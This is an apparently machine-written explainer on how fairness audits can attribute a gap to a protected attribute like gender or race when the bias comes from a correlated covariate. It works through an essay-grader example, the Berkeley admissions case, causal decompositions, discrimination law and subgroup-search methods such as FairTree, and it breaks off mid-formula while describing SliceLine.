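# Can a fairness audit wrongly flag a protected attribute that is only correlated with the biased covariate?

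## What a fairness audit measures and how a correlated covariate enters

A fairness audit is a statistical check on whether a model, such as a program that grades essays or screens job applicants, treats groups of people differently. The groups are usually defined by a protected attribute, which is a characteristic such as sex, race or age on which unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect. An audit can flag a protected attribute when the model is biased on a correlated covariate, meaning some other recorded feature that differs between the groups. Suppose an essay grader unfairly marks down one topic, and boys choose that topic more often than girls. Boys then lose more points to this bias on average, and an audit by gender will find the gap. The gap comes from the topic, not gender, because the grader takes just as much off a girl's essay on that topic. False attribution means naming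 the protected attribute as the source of such a gap.

### What goes into an audit

An auditor needs the model's predictions and a group label for each person. Most comparisons also need the true outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid or what score trained human raters gave an essay. The true outcome isn't needed if the auditor only wants to know how often each group gets a favourable decision. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) assumes only enough access to the model to submit cases and read its predictions. Covariates are optional, and many audits leave them out.

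The metric an auditor compares across groups depends on the model's output. For yes-or-no decisions, it may be the selection rate, which is the share of each group that gets a "yes", or an error rate, such as the share of people who deserved a "yes" but got a "no". For scores, a natural metric is the mean error, which is the predicted score minus the true score, averaged over the group. A negative mean error means the model underrates that group. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) describes the common practice of computing one metric separately for each group and taking any difference as evidence of unfairness. In automated test scoring, auditors put human and machine scores on a common standardised scale and average the difference within each group. *The many dimensions of algorithmic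 fairness in educational applications* (Loukina, Madnani and Zechner, 2019) explains that an average difference beyond 0.1 in either direction customarily calls for a closer look.

New York City law requires one such comparison. Employers there may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), specifies the calculation. The rule has applied since July 5, 2023, according to DCWP's web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor computes the selection rate for each sex, each race or ethnicity and each combination of them, then divides each rate by that of the most selected category. In the rule's example, 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women move forward,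 which gives women a ratio of 0.979. Black applicants move forward at 44% and white applicants at 52%, which gives Black applicants a ratio of 0.84.

The required calculation does not account for applicants' qualifications, the job or later performance. The worked example also pools applicants from several employers. If one group applies more often to the more selective employers, its pooled rate will be lower even when every employer treats the groups alike. The rule sets only a minimum, so an auditor may investigate this, but they cannot tell from a ratio of 0.84 alone whether the gap reflects unequal treatment or where each group applied.

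### Fixed groups, searched subgroups, and two ways to score an audit

The New York audit fixes its groups in advance. In a subgroup-search audit, the auditor instead gives an algorithm a list of recorded variables to search for the ones along which the model does worst. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) presents one such algorithm, with essay scoring among its intended uses. The algorithm tests every variable on the list, splits the cases at the point where the evidence of a difference is strongest, and repeats the procedure within each resulting group until no significant difference remains.

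A search can find problems that nobody thought to look for, but having more candidates also gives it more ways to select the wrong one. An audit with fixed groups can flag only the variables it includes. If gender is the only variable and the true source of the bias is the topic, the audit can flag only gender, and reading that flag as an explanation will be wrong.

This is why one number is not enough to rate an audit method. Power is the share of audits that flag something when a real effect is present. Precision is the share of an audit's flags that name the variable truly responsible. (Statisticians also use "precision" for the narrowness of a confidence interval, which is a different thing.) Take 1,000 imaginary audits of the grader that marks down one topic:

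| Result | Audits |
|---|---|
| Flags topic, the true source | 600 |
| Flags gender | 200 |
| Flags nothing | 200 |

Power is (600 + 200) / 1,000 = 0.80, and precision is 600 / 800 = 0.75. Power includes the 200 audits that flag gender, so a method that flagged gender every time would have a power of 1 and a precision of 0.

### The essay grader

This example is modelled on a scenario that Debelak simulated. Students choose among topics A, B and C. Of the boys, 70% choose A, 15% B and 15% C. Of the girls, 15% choose A, 70% B and 15% C. The grader gives every essay on topic A 0.3 points less than it deserves and scores the other essays correctly on average. It has no access to the writer's gender.

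| | Topic A | Topic B | Topic C | All essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of boys | 70% | 15% | 15% | 100% |
| Share of girls | 15% | 70% | 15% | 100% |
| Mean error, boys | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.21 |
| Mean error, girls | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.045 |
| Boys minus girls | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.165 |

Boys lose 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.21 points on average and girls lose 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045. The difference of 0.165 points is the marginal disparity, the gap between groups with nothing else held fixed. A conditional disparity is a gap that remains among cases with the same covariate values. There is none here, because the gap is zero among essays on the same topic, for all three topics.

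Boys are worse off whether the bias is against gender or topic, but the distinction matters when somebody tries to repair the grader. Suppose the school concludes from the flag that the grader is biased against boys and adds 0.165 points to every boy's score. The average gap between boys and girls disappears, and a second audit by gender finds no disparity. But boys who wrote on B or C now get 0.165 points they did not earn, girls who wrote on A are still 0.3 points short, and on every topic a boy outscores a girl whose essay is equally good. The repair has created a gender bias where there was none. Removing the penalty on topic A would have closed the gap and treated everyone correctly.

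### The omitted-variable formula

The arithmetic carries over to any covariate. Write the grader's error on an essay as

error = *a* + *d* × (boy) + *b* × (topic A) + noise,

where "boy" and "topic A" are 1 if true and 0 if not, *d* is whatever the grader does to boys as such, and *b* is what it does to topic A. Average this over the boys and the result is *a* + *d* + 0.70*b*. Average it over the girls and it is *a* + 0.15*b*. Subtract, and *a* drops out:

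**apparent gap = direct gap + covariate effect × difference in the covariate's mean between groups**

With *d* = 0 and *b* = −0.3, this gives −0.3 × 0.55 = −0.165. The last term is the covariate's contribution to the measured difference between groups. Econometricians call it omitted-variable bias because it appears when the analyst leaves out a relevant variable. With several covariates, each contributes one such term, and the terms are summed.

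Binkytė, Zhioua and Turki (2023), in *Dissecting Causal Biases*, derive the same quantity for linear models. With standardized variables, the leak is the strength of the covariate's link to the attribute times the strength of its effect on the outcome. They also cover the case where every variable is binary and the covariate's effect may differ between groups. If the groups are equal in size, their expression reduces to the difference in the covariate's share between the groups times the average of its two effects. They assume that the covariate influences the attribute (a confounder), whereas gender presumably influences the choice of topic (which makes topic a mediator). The leak in the marginal gap is the same size either way, but the correct interpretation may differ.

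Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, give the example of loan officers who look at an applicant's payment history. If payment history correlates with race and the researcher's data lack it, the analysis can suggest discrimination where none exists. They consider such omissions normal, because nobody can record everything relevant to a decision and most unrecorded factors will correlate at least weakly with race or gender.

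Comparing how decisions turned out, instead of how often they were favourable, does not solve the problem. In another example from Jung and colleagues, white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. If a bank lends to everyone whose chance is above 90%, 95% of white borrowers and 99% of black borrowers will repay. The difference makes it look as if the bank held black applicants to a stricter standard, even though it applied the same standard to everyone.

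Pfohl and colleagues make the point more generally. Suppose the outcome depends on the covariates in the same way in every group, and only the mix of covariates differs. Then even the best possible predictor will generally perform differently across groups, because some groups contain more hard cases. But among cases with the same covariates, any model that doesn't use group membership performs the same in every group, whether the model is good or bad. The essay grader is a bad model of this kind, and its flaw shows up as a gender gap that disappears when we compare essays with the same covariates.

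### A scorer that ignores native language and gets flagged for it

The covariate can also be less conspicuous than a topic, such as how well the test-taker speaks English. Loukina and colleagues at Educational Testing Service built simulated scorers for a test of spoken English. One took the human score, added random noise, and used a regression to convert the result back into a score. It used no information about native language. The audit still flagged two of the six languages. German speakers' scores were too low, at −0.13, and Japanese speakers' scores were too high, at +0.11, both past the 0.1 trigger.

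The noise causes these differences because a regression on a noisy signal pulls its predictions towards the middle of the scale, scoring weak answers too high and excellent ones too low. In this test, 41% of the German speakers' answers received the top human score, while 63% of the Japanese speakers' answers received one of the two lowest. When the researchers drew a new sample in which all six groups had the same spread of human scores, the differences for this scorer fell below 0.02.

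The harm to German speakers was real, since their mean score would have dropped from 3.35 to 3.16 on a four-point scale. But Loukina and colleagues point out that an engineer would waste time looking for something odd in how the scorer handles German speakers. The fix is to make the scorer more accurate at the ends of the scale.

### When the leak vanishes, when it is complete, and when it hides something

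The leak is a product, so it is zero if either factor is zero. Suppose boys and girls both chose topic A 42.5% of the time. Each group would lose 0.1275 points on average, so an audit by gender would correctly find no gender bias, although the grader would be as unfair to topic A as before.

The other way to get zero is for the covariate to have no effect, but similar accuracy across topics doesn't show that topic has no effect. A grader that is harsh on one topic can be about as accurate there as on a topic where it is generous. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) used a language model to grade 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, written on eight topics by speakers of 11 languages. The share of essays that the model put in the right proficiency band (low, medium or high) varied only between 76.8% and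 80.5% across topics, a difference well within chance. The model may still have graded some topics more harshly than others. On one topic it placed 78.6% of high-band essays and 81.6% of medium-band essays correctly, while on another it placed 63.4% and 89.5% correctly. Harsher scoring on the second topic would produce this pattern. Gayed interprets a similar reversal between German and Japanese writers as a sign of a consistent scoring offset.

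That offset also shows that some flags remain after closer analysis. Gayed found that, within each band, writers with a European first language scored 0.21 to 0.33 points higher than writers with an East Asian one, so the groups' different overall proficiency cannot fully explain the gap. It could still explain part of it, because three bands are coarse and European-language writers may sit nearer the top of each.

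At the opposite extreme, every boy writes on topic A and every girl on topic B, so the correlation is perfect. The difference in shares is now 1, and the apparent gap equals the entire topic penalty of 0.3 points. No topic has essays from both boys and girls, which statisticians call a lack of overlap. A grader that takes 0.3 points off topic A would therefore produce the same scores as one that takes 0.3 points off boys, and no analysis of these essays could tell the two apart.

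The most treacherous case is a direct bias that runs against the leak. Go back to the original shares and suppose the grader, besides marking down topic A, also gives boys a bonus:

| Bonus to boys on every topic | Leak from topic | Apparent gap, boys minus girls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.165 | −0.165 |
| 0.100 | −0.165 | −0.065 |
| 0.165 | −0.165 | 0 |
| 0.250 | −0.165 | +0.085 |

In the second row, the grader favours boys, but the audit shows a bias against them. In the third, the audit shows no bias, although the grader gives a girl 0.165 points less than a boy for an equally good essay on the same topic. An audit that ignores covariates can therefore miss a biased model as well as wrongly flag an unbiased one.

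The reversal in the second row has occurred in a real scoring engine. Loukina and colleagues compared German speakers with Spanish speakers and found that the engine's error was 0.11 points lower for the Germans overall, which suggests that it underrates them. Among speakers with the same human score, the Germans' error was 0.16 points higher. By the formula, the difference in proficiency between the two groups must have contributed about −0.27 points, enough to make a bias in the Germans' favour look like a bias against them.

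### More data makes the misleading flag more certain

A larger sample, the usual remedy for a doubtful statistical finding, makes a wrong flag more likely here. In the standard formula, which Singh and colleagues give, the variance of an estimated gap is the sum of the two groups' variances, each divided by that group's sample size. As the sample grows, the uncertainty shrinks and the estimate settles on the true marginal gap, which is 0.165 points in the essay example, not zero.

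Assume that the grader's errors on any one topic have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and that the audit covers equal numbers of boys and girls. The formula then gives:

| Essays in the audit | 95% interval around a gap of 0.165 | Chance of a significant gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.04 to 0.37 | 36% |
| 600 | 0.08 to 0.25 | 98% |
| 6,000 | 0.14 to 0.19 | practically 100% |

An auditor who followed the tutorial and planned for the usual 80% power would need only about 306 essays, and the audit would then have a good chance of flagging gender in a grader that ignores gender. The significance test works correctly here, because it rejects the false hypothesis that the grader's mean error is equal for boys and girls.

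A larger sample reduces errors due to chance, but it does not stop an audit from flagging an attribute that is correlated with the biased covariate. In Debelak's basic simulation, the search algorithm was given five variables, only one of which was related to the model's errors. For an effect of 0.15 points, the better of the two versions of FairTree had a power of 0.055 with 100 cases and 0.975 with 1,000, and its precision rose from 0.673 to 0.999. The other four variables could be flagged only by chance, and more data made that less likely. In the essay example, gender is related to the errors through the topic, and adding more essays does not weaken that relationship.

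## What a flag claims: a gap, a gap among comparable people, or a cause

"The grader is biased by gender" can mean that the grader's errors differ on average between boys and girls, that they differ between boys and girls who wrote on the same topic, or that the grader would have given the same essay a different score if someone of the other sex had written it. Evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the others, though readers can easily confuse the claims.

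In the formal versions of these claims, Y is the grader's error on an essay, E is an average, and the vertical bar means "among". Y(boy, t) is the error the grader would make on an essay on topic t if a boy had written it.

- Marginal disparity: E[Y | boy] − E[Y | girl] ≠ 0
- Conditional disparity: E[Y | boy, topic t] − E[Y | girl, topic t] ≠ 0 for at least one topic t
- Causal effect of gender with the topic held fixed: E[Y(boy, t) − Y(girl, t)] ≠ 0 for at least one topic t

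For the essay grader, only the marginal claim is true, because the overall gap is −0.165. The conditional claim is false because the gap is zero on every topic, and the causal claim is false because the grader gives the same essay the same score whoever wrote it.

The last two claims are either both true or both false here only because topic alone affects the grader's average error. Suppose boys also write shorter essays on every topic, and the grader underrates short essays. Boys and girls writing on the same topic would then get different errors on average, even though the grader ignores gender. An auditor who recorded topic but not length could not distinguish this from a bias against boys.

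An average can also hide an effect. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) describe a hypothetical startup where being a man raises a younger applicant's chance of a job by 20 percentage points and lowers an older applicant's chance by the same amount. If half the applicants are young, the average effect of sex is zero, even though sex affects hiring in both age groups. The definitions above therefore use "at least one topic" rather than an average over topics.

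### Berkeley's graduate admissions

The best-known real case is graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley, for fall 1973. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) examined 12,763 applications, 8,442 of them from men. The university admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women. If both sexes had had equal chances, it would have admitted 277 more women, and a shortfall that large would almost never arise by chance.

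Bickel and colleagues used "bias" for an association between applicants' sex and the admission decision, which is close to a marginal disparity. They kept "discrimination" for the causal claim that an applicant's sex influenced the decision even though it was irrelevant to the qualifications for entry.

Departments made most of the admissions decisions, so the researchers looked for the departments responsible. Of the 85 that could be compared, only four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a combined shortfall of 26. Six others had a combined shortfall of 64 men. These departmental results did not seem to account for the overall shortfall of 277 women.

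The explanation was where people had applied. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English and 2% of the applicants to mechanical engineering, and the departments that attracted many women tended to be hard for anyone to enter. Bickel and colleagues calculated how many women each department would be expected to admit, and the total was 1,432.9. The university had admitted 1,493 women, about 60 more than expected. A deviation that large in either direction would occur by chance about 3 times in 1,000.

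A teaching page from the University of Pennsylvania, *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, reproduces a textbook table of the six largest departments, where the pattern is starker:

| Department | Admission rate, men | Admission rate, women | Male applicants | Female applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
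| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

The overall gap in these six departments is 14 points before rounding, compared with just under 10 for the whole campus. Yet women did better than men in four of the departments and only slightly worse in the other two.

The size of the gap among comparable applicants depends on which mix of applications the analyst uses. On a companion page from the University of Pennsylvania, weighting each department by its total number of applicants gives an admission rate of 39% for men and 43% for women. Applying men's admission rate in each department to the applications women actually made gives 30.3%, the same as women's real rate. Applying women's rates to men's applications gives 51.5%, compared with men's real rate of 44.5%.

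The same table can give a gap of zero, four or seven points in women's favour. Most of the difference among these figures comes from department A, which admitted women at a much higher rate than men but received few applications from women. None of the three figures is close to a gap of 14 points against women.

Admission rates by department don't settle the causal claim, though. Bickel and colleagues assumed that the men and women applying to a given department were equally qualified, and they acknowledged that this would be very hard to test in practice. If the 108 women who applied to department A were much stronger candidates than the 825 men, admission rates of 82% for women and 62% for men could come from equal treatment, or even from a bias against women. The Berkeley case is a good counterexample to the inference that a campus-wide gap means departments discriminated. It is weaker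 evidence that every department was fair, and the researchers allowed that there might be individual cases of prejudice.

They also worried that the aggregate table would have made federal agencies feel justified in withholding research money from the university. That money supported women students as well as men.

### The argument that the flag is a mistake

Berkeley suggests an argument against flagging gender in the essay example. It has three premises:

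1. Among essays on the same topic, the gap between boys and girls vanishes.
2. A gap that vanishes among comparable cases is not due to the attribute.
3. An audit should report only gaps that are due to the attribute.

If all three are true, an audit that flags gender for this grader has made a mistake.

The example stipulates that the gap vanishes within topics, so that premise can't be disputed here. In a real audit, the auditor would have to check it with data, and the result would depend on whether they had recorded the right covariate in enough detail. The other two premises are much easier to dispute.

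### Confounder or mediator

Whether a gap that vanishes among comparable cases is "due to the attribute" depends on how the covariate came to differ between the groups.

An audit can wrongly flag a protected attribute as the cause of a gap when it is only correlated with the cause. Binkytė and colleagues imagine a hiring program that selects conservatives more often than liberals. Rich people tend to be more conservative, and they can also afford the universities and training that get applicants selected. Wealth is a confounder because it is associated with political belief and affects the outcome, but is not a consequence of political belief. Among applicants of equal wealth the gap disappears, so it would be wrong to say that the liberals were rejected because of their politics.

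Essay topic is different if boys choose topic A partly because of their gender, say because adults have encouraged certain interests in them since childhood. Gender then influences topic, which influences the score, so topic is a mediator. The gap still vanishes among essays on the same topic. But if a typical boy had been a girl, he would have been less likely to choose topic A and would have lost fewer points on average, so in that sense his gender lowered his score.

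We cannot tell from the essays alone which explanation is true. Suppose teachers assign the topics, and the sample happens to contain more boys than girls from a district whose teachers assign topic A. The district would then be a confounder, and every share and every error could be the same as before even though gender led nobody to topic A.

Plečko and Bareinboim give a general way to keep these cases apart. They split a marginal disparity into direct, indirect and spurious effects. Write W(girl) for the topics that students would choose as girls and W(boy) for the topics they would choose as boys. Then:

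- direct effect = E[Y(boy, W(girl))] − E[Y(girl, W(girl))]
- indirect effect = E[Y(boy, W(boy))] − E[Y(boy, W(girl))]

The direct effect changes the writer's gender and leaves the topics alone. The indirect effect keeps the gender fixed and changes the topics to what the other gender would have chosen. Together they make up the total effect of gender. Whatever remains of the marginal disparity is the spurious effect, which comes from differences between the groups that gender did not bring about:

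**marginal disparity = direct effect + indirect effect + spurious effect**

(Plečko and Bareinboim define the indirect effect for the opposite change, from boy to girl, so in their formula it has a minus sign.) Three quite different situations produce the same flag:

| What is going on | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Marginal disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender influences topic choice; grader penalises topic A | 0 | −0.165 | 0 | −0.165 |
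| More boys come from a district that assigns topic A; grader penalises topic A | 0 | 0 | −0.165 | −0.165 |
| Grader penalises boys and ignores topic | −0.165 | 0 | 0 | −0.165 |

*Fair Enough?* (2023) distinguishes indirect from spurious effects by causal order. Indirect effects come after the attribute, while spurious effects come from something before it. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version of this distinction that computes the direct and indirect effects within one group at a time.

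Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate the problem with a fictional lawsuit over college admissions. In the true model, 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science departments, which admit 80% of applicants. The rest apply to arts departments, which admit 10%. Sex plays no part in the admission decision. The plaintiffs' experts propose a rival model in which the department has no effect and being male raises the chance of admission by 14 percentage points. Both models produce a 14-point gap between men's and women's admission rates, so a court that knows only the gap can't tell which model is true.

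Recording the department would rule out the rival model, which implies a 14-point gap inside each department, while the true model implies none. It would not distinguish an indirect effect from a spurious one, because the gap inside departments is zero in both cases. To distinguish them, the analyst needs to know why men and women apply to different departments, and has to learn that from outside the admissions records.

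The split can be applied to the six Berkeley departments if sex influenced the choice of department and no hidden factor distorts the comparison. Applying the men's admission rates to the women's applications is then the calculation for the direct effect, which is about zero. The indirect effect accounts for all 14 points.

Bickel and colleagues said much the same in words. They thought that women were "shunted by their socialization and education" toward crowded and poorly funded fields. Mathematics was a large part of the explanation, because the departments that required more of it were generally easier to enter and fewer women had the preparation. On this account, the admissions committees were fair on the whole, but sex still affected who got into Berkeley.

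Real cases often mix the mechanisms. In Broward County, Florida, a program called COMPAS predicts whether people on parole will reoffend. Plečko and Bareinboim report that it was 9 percentage points more likely to classify non-white people as high-risk than white people. They treat age and sex as confounders, because both are associated with race but not caused by it, and the number of earlier offences as a mediator. Each of these could contribute to the gap, and so could race directly.

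If the essay grader's gender gap disappears among essays on the same topic, that shows only that gender doesn't *directly* cause the gap, provided no other important factor went unrecorded. This is enough for the developer, who needs to know that the fault lies in how the grader treats topic A, but it doesn't explain why boys end up with lower marks.

### When the covariate serves as a proxy

Gender may also be the reason the topic penalty exists, even when the gap within topics is zero. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, distinguishes the things people mean when they call one variable a proxy for another. The essay grader meets several of the usual criteria: topic is correlated with gender, the grader uses topic but not gender, and boys end up worse off as a result. Another criterion is whether the grader penalises topic A *because* topic A is correlated with gender.

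Suppose human raters unfairly take 0.3 points off every boy's essay, whatever the topic, and a developer trains a grader on their scores without giving it the students' gender. If there are as many boys as girls, boys write 82% of the essays on topic A and 18% of those on topic B. A grader that can use only the topic will learn to take about 0.25 points off essays on topic A, 0.05 off those on topic B and 0.15 off those on topic C. Relative to what their essays deserve, boys then score 0.11 points lower than girls overall, but there is no gap between boys and girls who write on the same topic.

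An auditor who compared essays on the same topic would find no gender gap in this case. Yet the penalty on topic A is higher only because the raters were unfair to boys. Tschantz declines to name a single correct definition of proxy discrimination, which seems wise, but this case meets more of the criteria than the original grader does. An auditor who saw only scores, topics and genders could not tell the two graders apart without finding out where the penalty came from.

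### What discrimination law requires

The third premise was that an audit should report only what is due to the attribute. Discrimination law in several places is broader, because a rule that is neutral on its face can be unlawful if it puts one group at a disadvantage.

The outcome of two employment cases that the UK Supreme Court decided together as *Essop and others v Home Office (UK Border Agency)* (2017) depended on this point. In one, the Home Office required staff to pass a general skills test before promotion to certain grades. According to the judgment, which Employment Cases Update published as *Essop & Ors v UK Border Agency* (2017), the pass rate of Black and minority ethnic candidates was 40.3% of the white candidates' rate, and the pass rate of candidates aged 35 or over was 37.4% of the younger candidates' rate. Nobody knew why the rates differed. The Home Office argued that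 the claimants had to prove the reason, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, direct discrimination requires a causal link between the protected characteristic and the treatment, while indirect discrimination requires one between the employer's practice and the disadvantage. A claimant alleging indirect discrimination does not have to explain why the practice disadvantages the group. The employer can still defend the practice as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The court sent the claims back to an employment tribunal.

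The companion case is closer to the essay grader because everyone knew the reason for the pay gap. Mr Naeem, an imam, worked as a prison chaplain. In April 2011 Muslim chaplains earned an average basic salary of £31,847 and Christian chaplains £33,811. Pay rose with length of service, and the Prison Service had employed Muslim chaplains on salaries only since 2002. A Christian and a Muslim chaplain with the same start date and appraisal record earned the same. There was a marginal disparity of £1,964 but no disparity conditional on start date and appraisal record.

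An appeal tribunal had held that the comparison should leave out chaplains who started before 2002, which in statistical terms is an adjustment for start date. The Supreme Court rejected that approach and compared all the chaplains whom the pay scheme affected. It also rejected the Court of Appeal's view that the reason for the disadvantage must be something peculiar to the claimant's religion or race. Lady Hale, who gave the judgment, observed that both the practice and the background reason are "but for" causes, so removing either would solve the problem.

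Mr Naeem still lost, because the employment tribunal had found that his disadvantage was no more than the Prison Service needed for an orderly transition to a shorter pay scale. The employer had to justify the gap, but the gap was not unlawful in itself.

The same reasoning would make the essay grader hard to defend. Its penalty on topic A puts boys at a disadvantage, and because the penalty is undeserved by definition, it is hard to see what legitimate aim it could serve. But a boy who wrote on topic B would have no grounds for complaint, since the penalty did not lower his grade. The court said something similar about candidates who failed the skills test because they did not show up for it.

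A topic penalty would not be direct discrimination, except perhaps where topic corresponds exactly with gender. The judgment cites an earlier case, *James v Eastleigh Borough Council*, in which using retirement age as a criterion counted as direct discrimination because it corresponded exactly with sex. The same principle might apply if every boy wrote on topic A and no girl did. In that situation, no analysis of the essays could separate topic from gender either.

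American law similarly distinguishes disparate treatment, where decisions are based on the attribute itself, from disparate impact, where neutral practices have unequal results. Plečko and Bareinboim connect disparate treatment with direct effects and disparate impact with indirect and spurious effects. An employer can defend a practice that has a disparate impact by showing business necessity, so an auditor may have to work out how much of a gap comes from covariates that the employer had good reason to use.

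In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact law, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal funds. Neither the order nor the rule change could repeal state and city laws or Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the employment statute to which Congress added disparate impact in 1991.

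The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), one of those city laws, requires the hiring-tool audits. It calls for a test of "disparate impact", but the audits' ratios do not adjust for other variables, and the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool selected women at half the rate of men would still comply if it commissioned the yearly audit, published a summary and notified candidates. Employers who skip these steps face fines of up to $1,500 per violation. The law does not limit any right candidates have to sue on other grounds.

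New York therefore makes employers publish a marginal disparity and leaves its interpretation open. This is a defensible requirement for an audit because the gap is real, the people it disadvantages have an interest in knowing about it, and it may be the first evidence in a legal claim. For the essay grader, it is correct to report that boys lose 0.165 points more than girls, but false to say that the grader marks boys down for being boys, even if a court would hear a claim about the gap.

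### Can anyone separate sex or race from its correlates?

All of this assumes that gender and topic are separate, so that it makes sense to change one and hold the other fixed. Some scholars doubt that this works for race and sex in general.

Maya Sen and Omar Wasow, in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016), argue that race is a bundle of elements, including skin colour, dialect, neighbourhood and class, rather than a single trait whose effect a researcher could isolate. It is therefore unclear what it would mean to change a person's race and keep everything else the same, because much of "everything else" belongs to the bundle. They propose that researchers study one element at a time, for instance by varying a cue such as the name on a job application.

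Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann go further in *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* (2020). Causal diagrams like Plečko and Bareinboim's assume modularity, which means that one can alter one causal path without changing the others. Applied to sex, this presupposes that sex first exists on its own and then causes people's interests, jobs and treatment by others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this is a conceptual mistake, because many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what it is to be a woman or a man in a given society. On this view, choosing English over engineering may not be an effect of sex at all, and splitting Berkeley's 14 points into direct and indirect parts would separate things that together make up sex.

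Plečko and Bareinboim answer a cruder form of the objection, that nobody can intervene on a person's race or sex. They agree that nobody means to, but reply that the quantity is still well defined once one has specified a causal model. This is fair, but it doesn't answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection, which is that a model of that form cannot describe sex correctly.

There is a better reply when the decision-maker is a program. As Tschantz notes, one can run a model repeatedly on chosen inputs and observe the outputs, and once all the inputs are fixed, nothing else about the person can affect the result. We can therefore test whether the grader responds to topic A without a theory of gender. The objection also doesn't apply to the marginal and conditional disparities, since they are only averages over recorded groups. It can still be raised against the inference that a gap due to topic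 is not about gender.

With essay topics, that step looks harmless to most people, because choosing topic A is hardly part of being a boy. It looks much worse with dialect. Suppose a grader marks down features of African American English in essays where dialect should not count. Among essays in the same dialect, Black and white students would get equal errors, and the arithmetic would be the same as in the original example. An auditor could truthfully report that the grader responds to dialect and has no access to race. Most people would not accept that as a reason to withdraw the flag on race, and they would be right if dialect is part of what constitutes race.

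## How often subgroup-search audits name the wrong variable

A subgroup-search audit that tests both gender and topic sometimes names the wrong one. Debelak simulated audits of an essay grader that was biased against one topic and ignored gender, and the recommended version of FairTree named a wrong variable in about a third of these audits.

### From exam questions to model errors

FairTree adapts a method from psychometrics for finding unfair exam questions. A question shows "differential item functioning" if people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. In *A New Stopping Criterion for Rasch Trees*, Henninger, Debelak and Strobl (2022) give the example of a maths problem written in English, which may be harder for students with another native language even if they are just as good at maths.

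The usual way to look for such questions is to compare two chosen groups, such as men and women. Strobl, Kopf and Zeileis (2011), in *A new method for detecting differential item functioning in the Rasch model*, proposed searching for the groups instead. Their method, the Rasch tree, first estimates each question's difficulty for all test-takers together. It then checks whether the difficulties shift with age, gender or any other recorded characteristic, splits the test-takers on the characteristic with the strongest evidence of a shift, and repeats the process within each group. They tried it on 1,075 Bavarian students who had taken a general-knowledge quiz from the magazine *Spiegel*. The tree split first on gender, then on age and on how often the students read the magazine's website. A question about Down syndrome, for example, was easier for the women.

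Strobl and colleagues warned against treating a splitting variable as the cause, because it may only stand in for a true cause that nobody recorded. For example, if exam passages about physics put women at a disadvantage, the reason may be that girls get less encouragement to take an interest in physics. Debelak's simulation is an easier test because the true cause is one of the variables searched.

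### How FairTree chooses a variable

FairTree keeps the tree but looks at a model's errors instead of the difficulty of exam questions. Its main version, the fluctuation test, would work like this on the essay grader:

1. Subtract each essay's true score from its predicted score, then subtract the average error, so that the errors sum to zero.
2. Sort the essays by one covariate, for instance all the boys and then all the girls.
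3. Add up the errors in that order and note where the running total is furthest from zero.
4. Divide this peak by σ√n, where n is the number of essays and σ is the standard deviation of the errors, and convert the result into a p-value.
5. Do the same for every other covariate, and split the essays on the one with the smallest p-value, at the place where its running total peaked.
6. Start again within each part, until no p-value is small enough.

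Suppose three boys have errors of −0.2, −0.1 and −0.3 after step 1, and three girls have errors of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. The running total is −0.2, −0.3, −0.6, −0.3, −0.2, 0, which is furthest from zero after the last boy. If each gender had a mixture of positive and negative errors, the total would stay closer to zero. When a covariate is unrelated to the errors, the scaled peak from step 4 exceeds 1.358 only about 5% of the time in large samples.

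When FairTree tests several covariates, one may pass that threshold by chance, so it applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. It also computes a second running total, from the squared errors, to find groups for which the model's predictions are erratic rather than consistently too low or too high.

Topics have no natural order, so FairTree sorts them by their mean error. Using the same essays to choose the order and run the test would exaggerate the differences between topics. For unordered covariates with three or more categories, FairTree therefore uses half the essays to find the order and the other half for the test. Gender has only two categories, so its test uses all the essays.

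The other version of FairTree is a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels 5,000 times and checks how often the shuffled groups differ as much in average loss as the real ones. The loss in the simulations is squared error, which counts a score 0.3 too low the same as one 0.3 too high.

### SliceFinder and SliceLine

Alternatives to FairTree look for "slices", sets of cases that share one or more feature values, such as women with a doctorate. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) introduced SliceFinder, which compares the model's loss on each slice with its loss on all the other cases. It reports a slice if the difference is statistically significant and larger than a user-set threshold. It ranks slices defined by fewer feature values first, and then by size, largest first.

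SliceLine replaces the threshold with a score. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, define it as

score = α × (slice's mean loss / overall mean loss − 1) − (1 − α) × (all cases / cases in slice − 1).

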